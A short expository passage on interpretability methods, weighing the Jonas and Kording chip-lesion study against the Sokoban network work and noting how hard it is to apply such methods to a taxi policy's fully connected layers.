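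One could reply to Jonas and Kording that a chip is an unfair test. Engineers design chips to depend on every part working exactly, so losing one transistor can stop the whole machine. Trained networks often have backups, which makes false alarms like the Donkey Kong transistor less common.

A stronger reply is that the chip study's methods were too limited. Three games cover only a small range of behaviour, and an investigator could write simple programs that each use one operation of the chip. Sokoban researchers did something similar by building levels with exactly two routes. They also used their network's weights to predict the effects of new interventions, which is a much harder test than finding a part whose removal does damage.

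However, they had the advantage of a network with a neuron for each square of the board, so they could see a path as a line of active neurons on a map. The taxi policy's fully connected layers have no such map, so a researcher who wanted to learn how the policy handles low fuel would first have to find out which neurons belong together.
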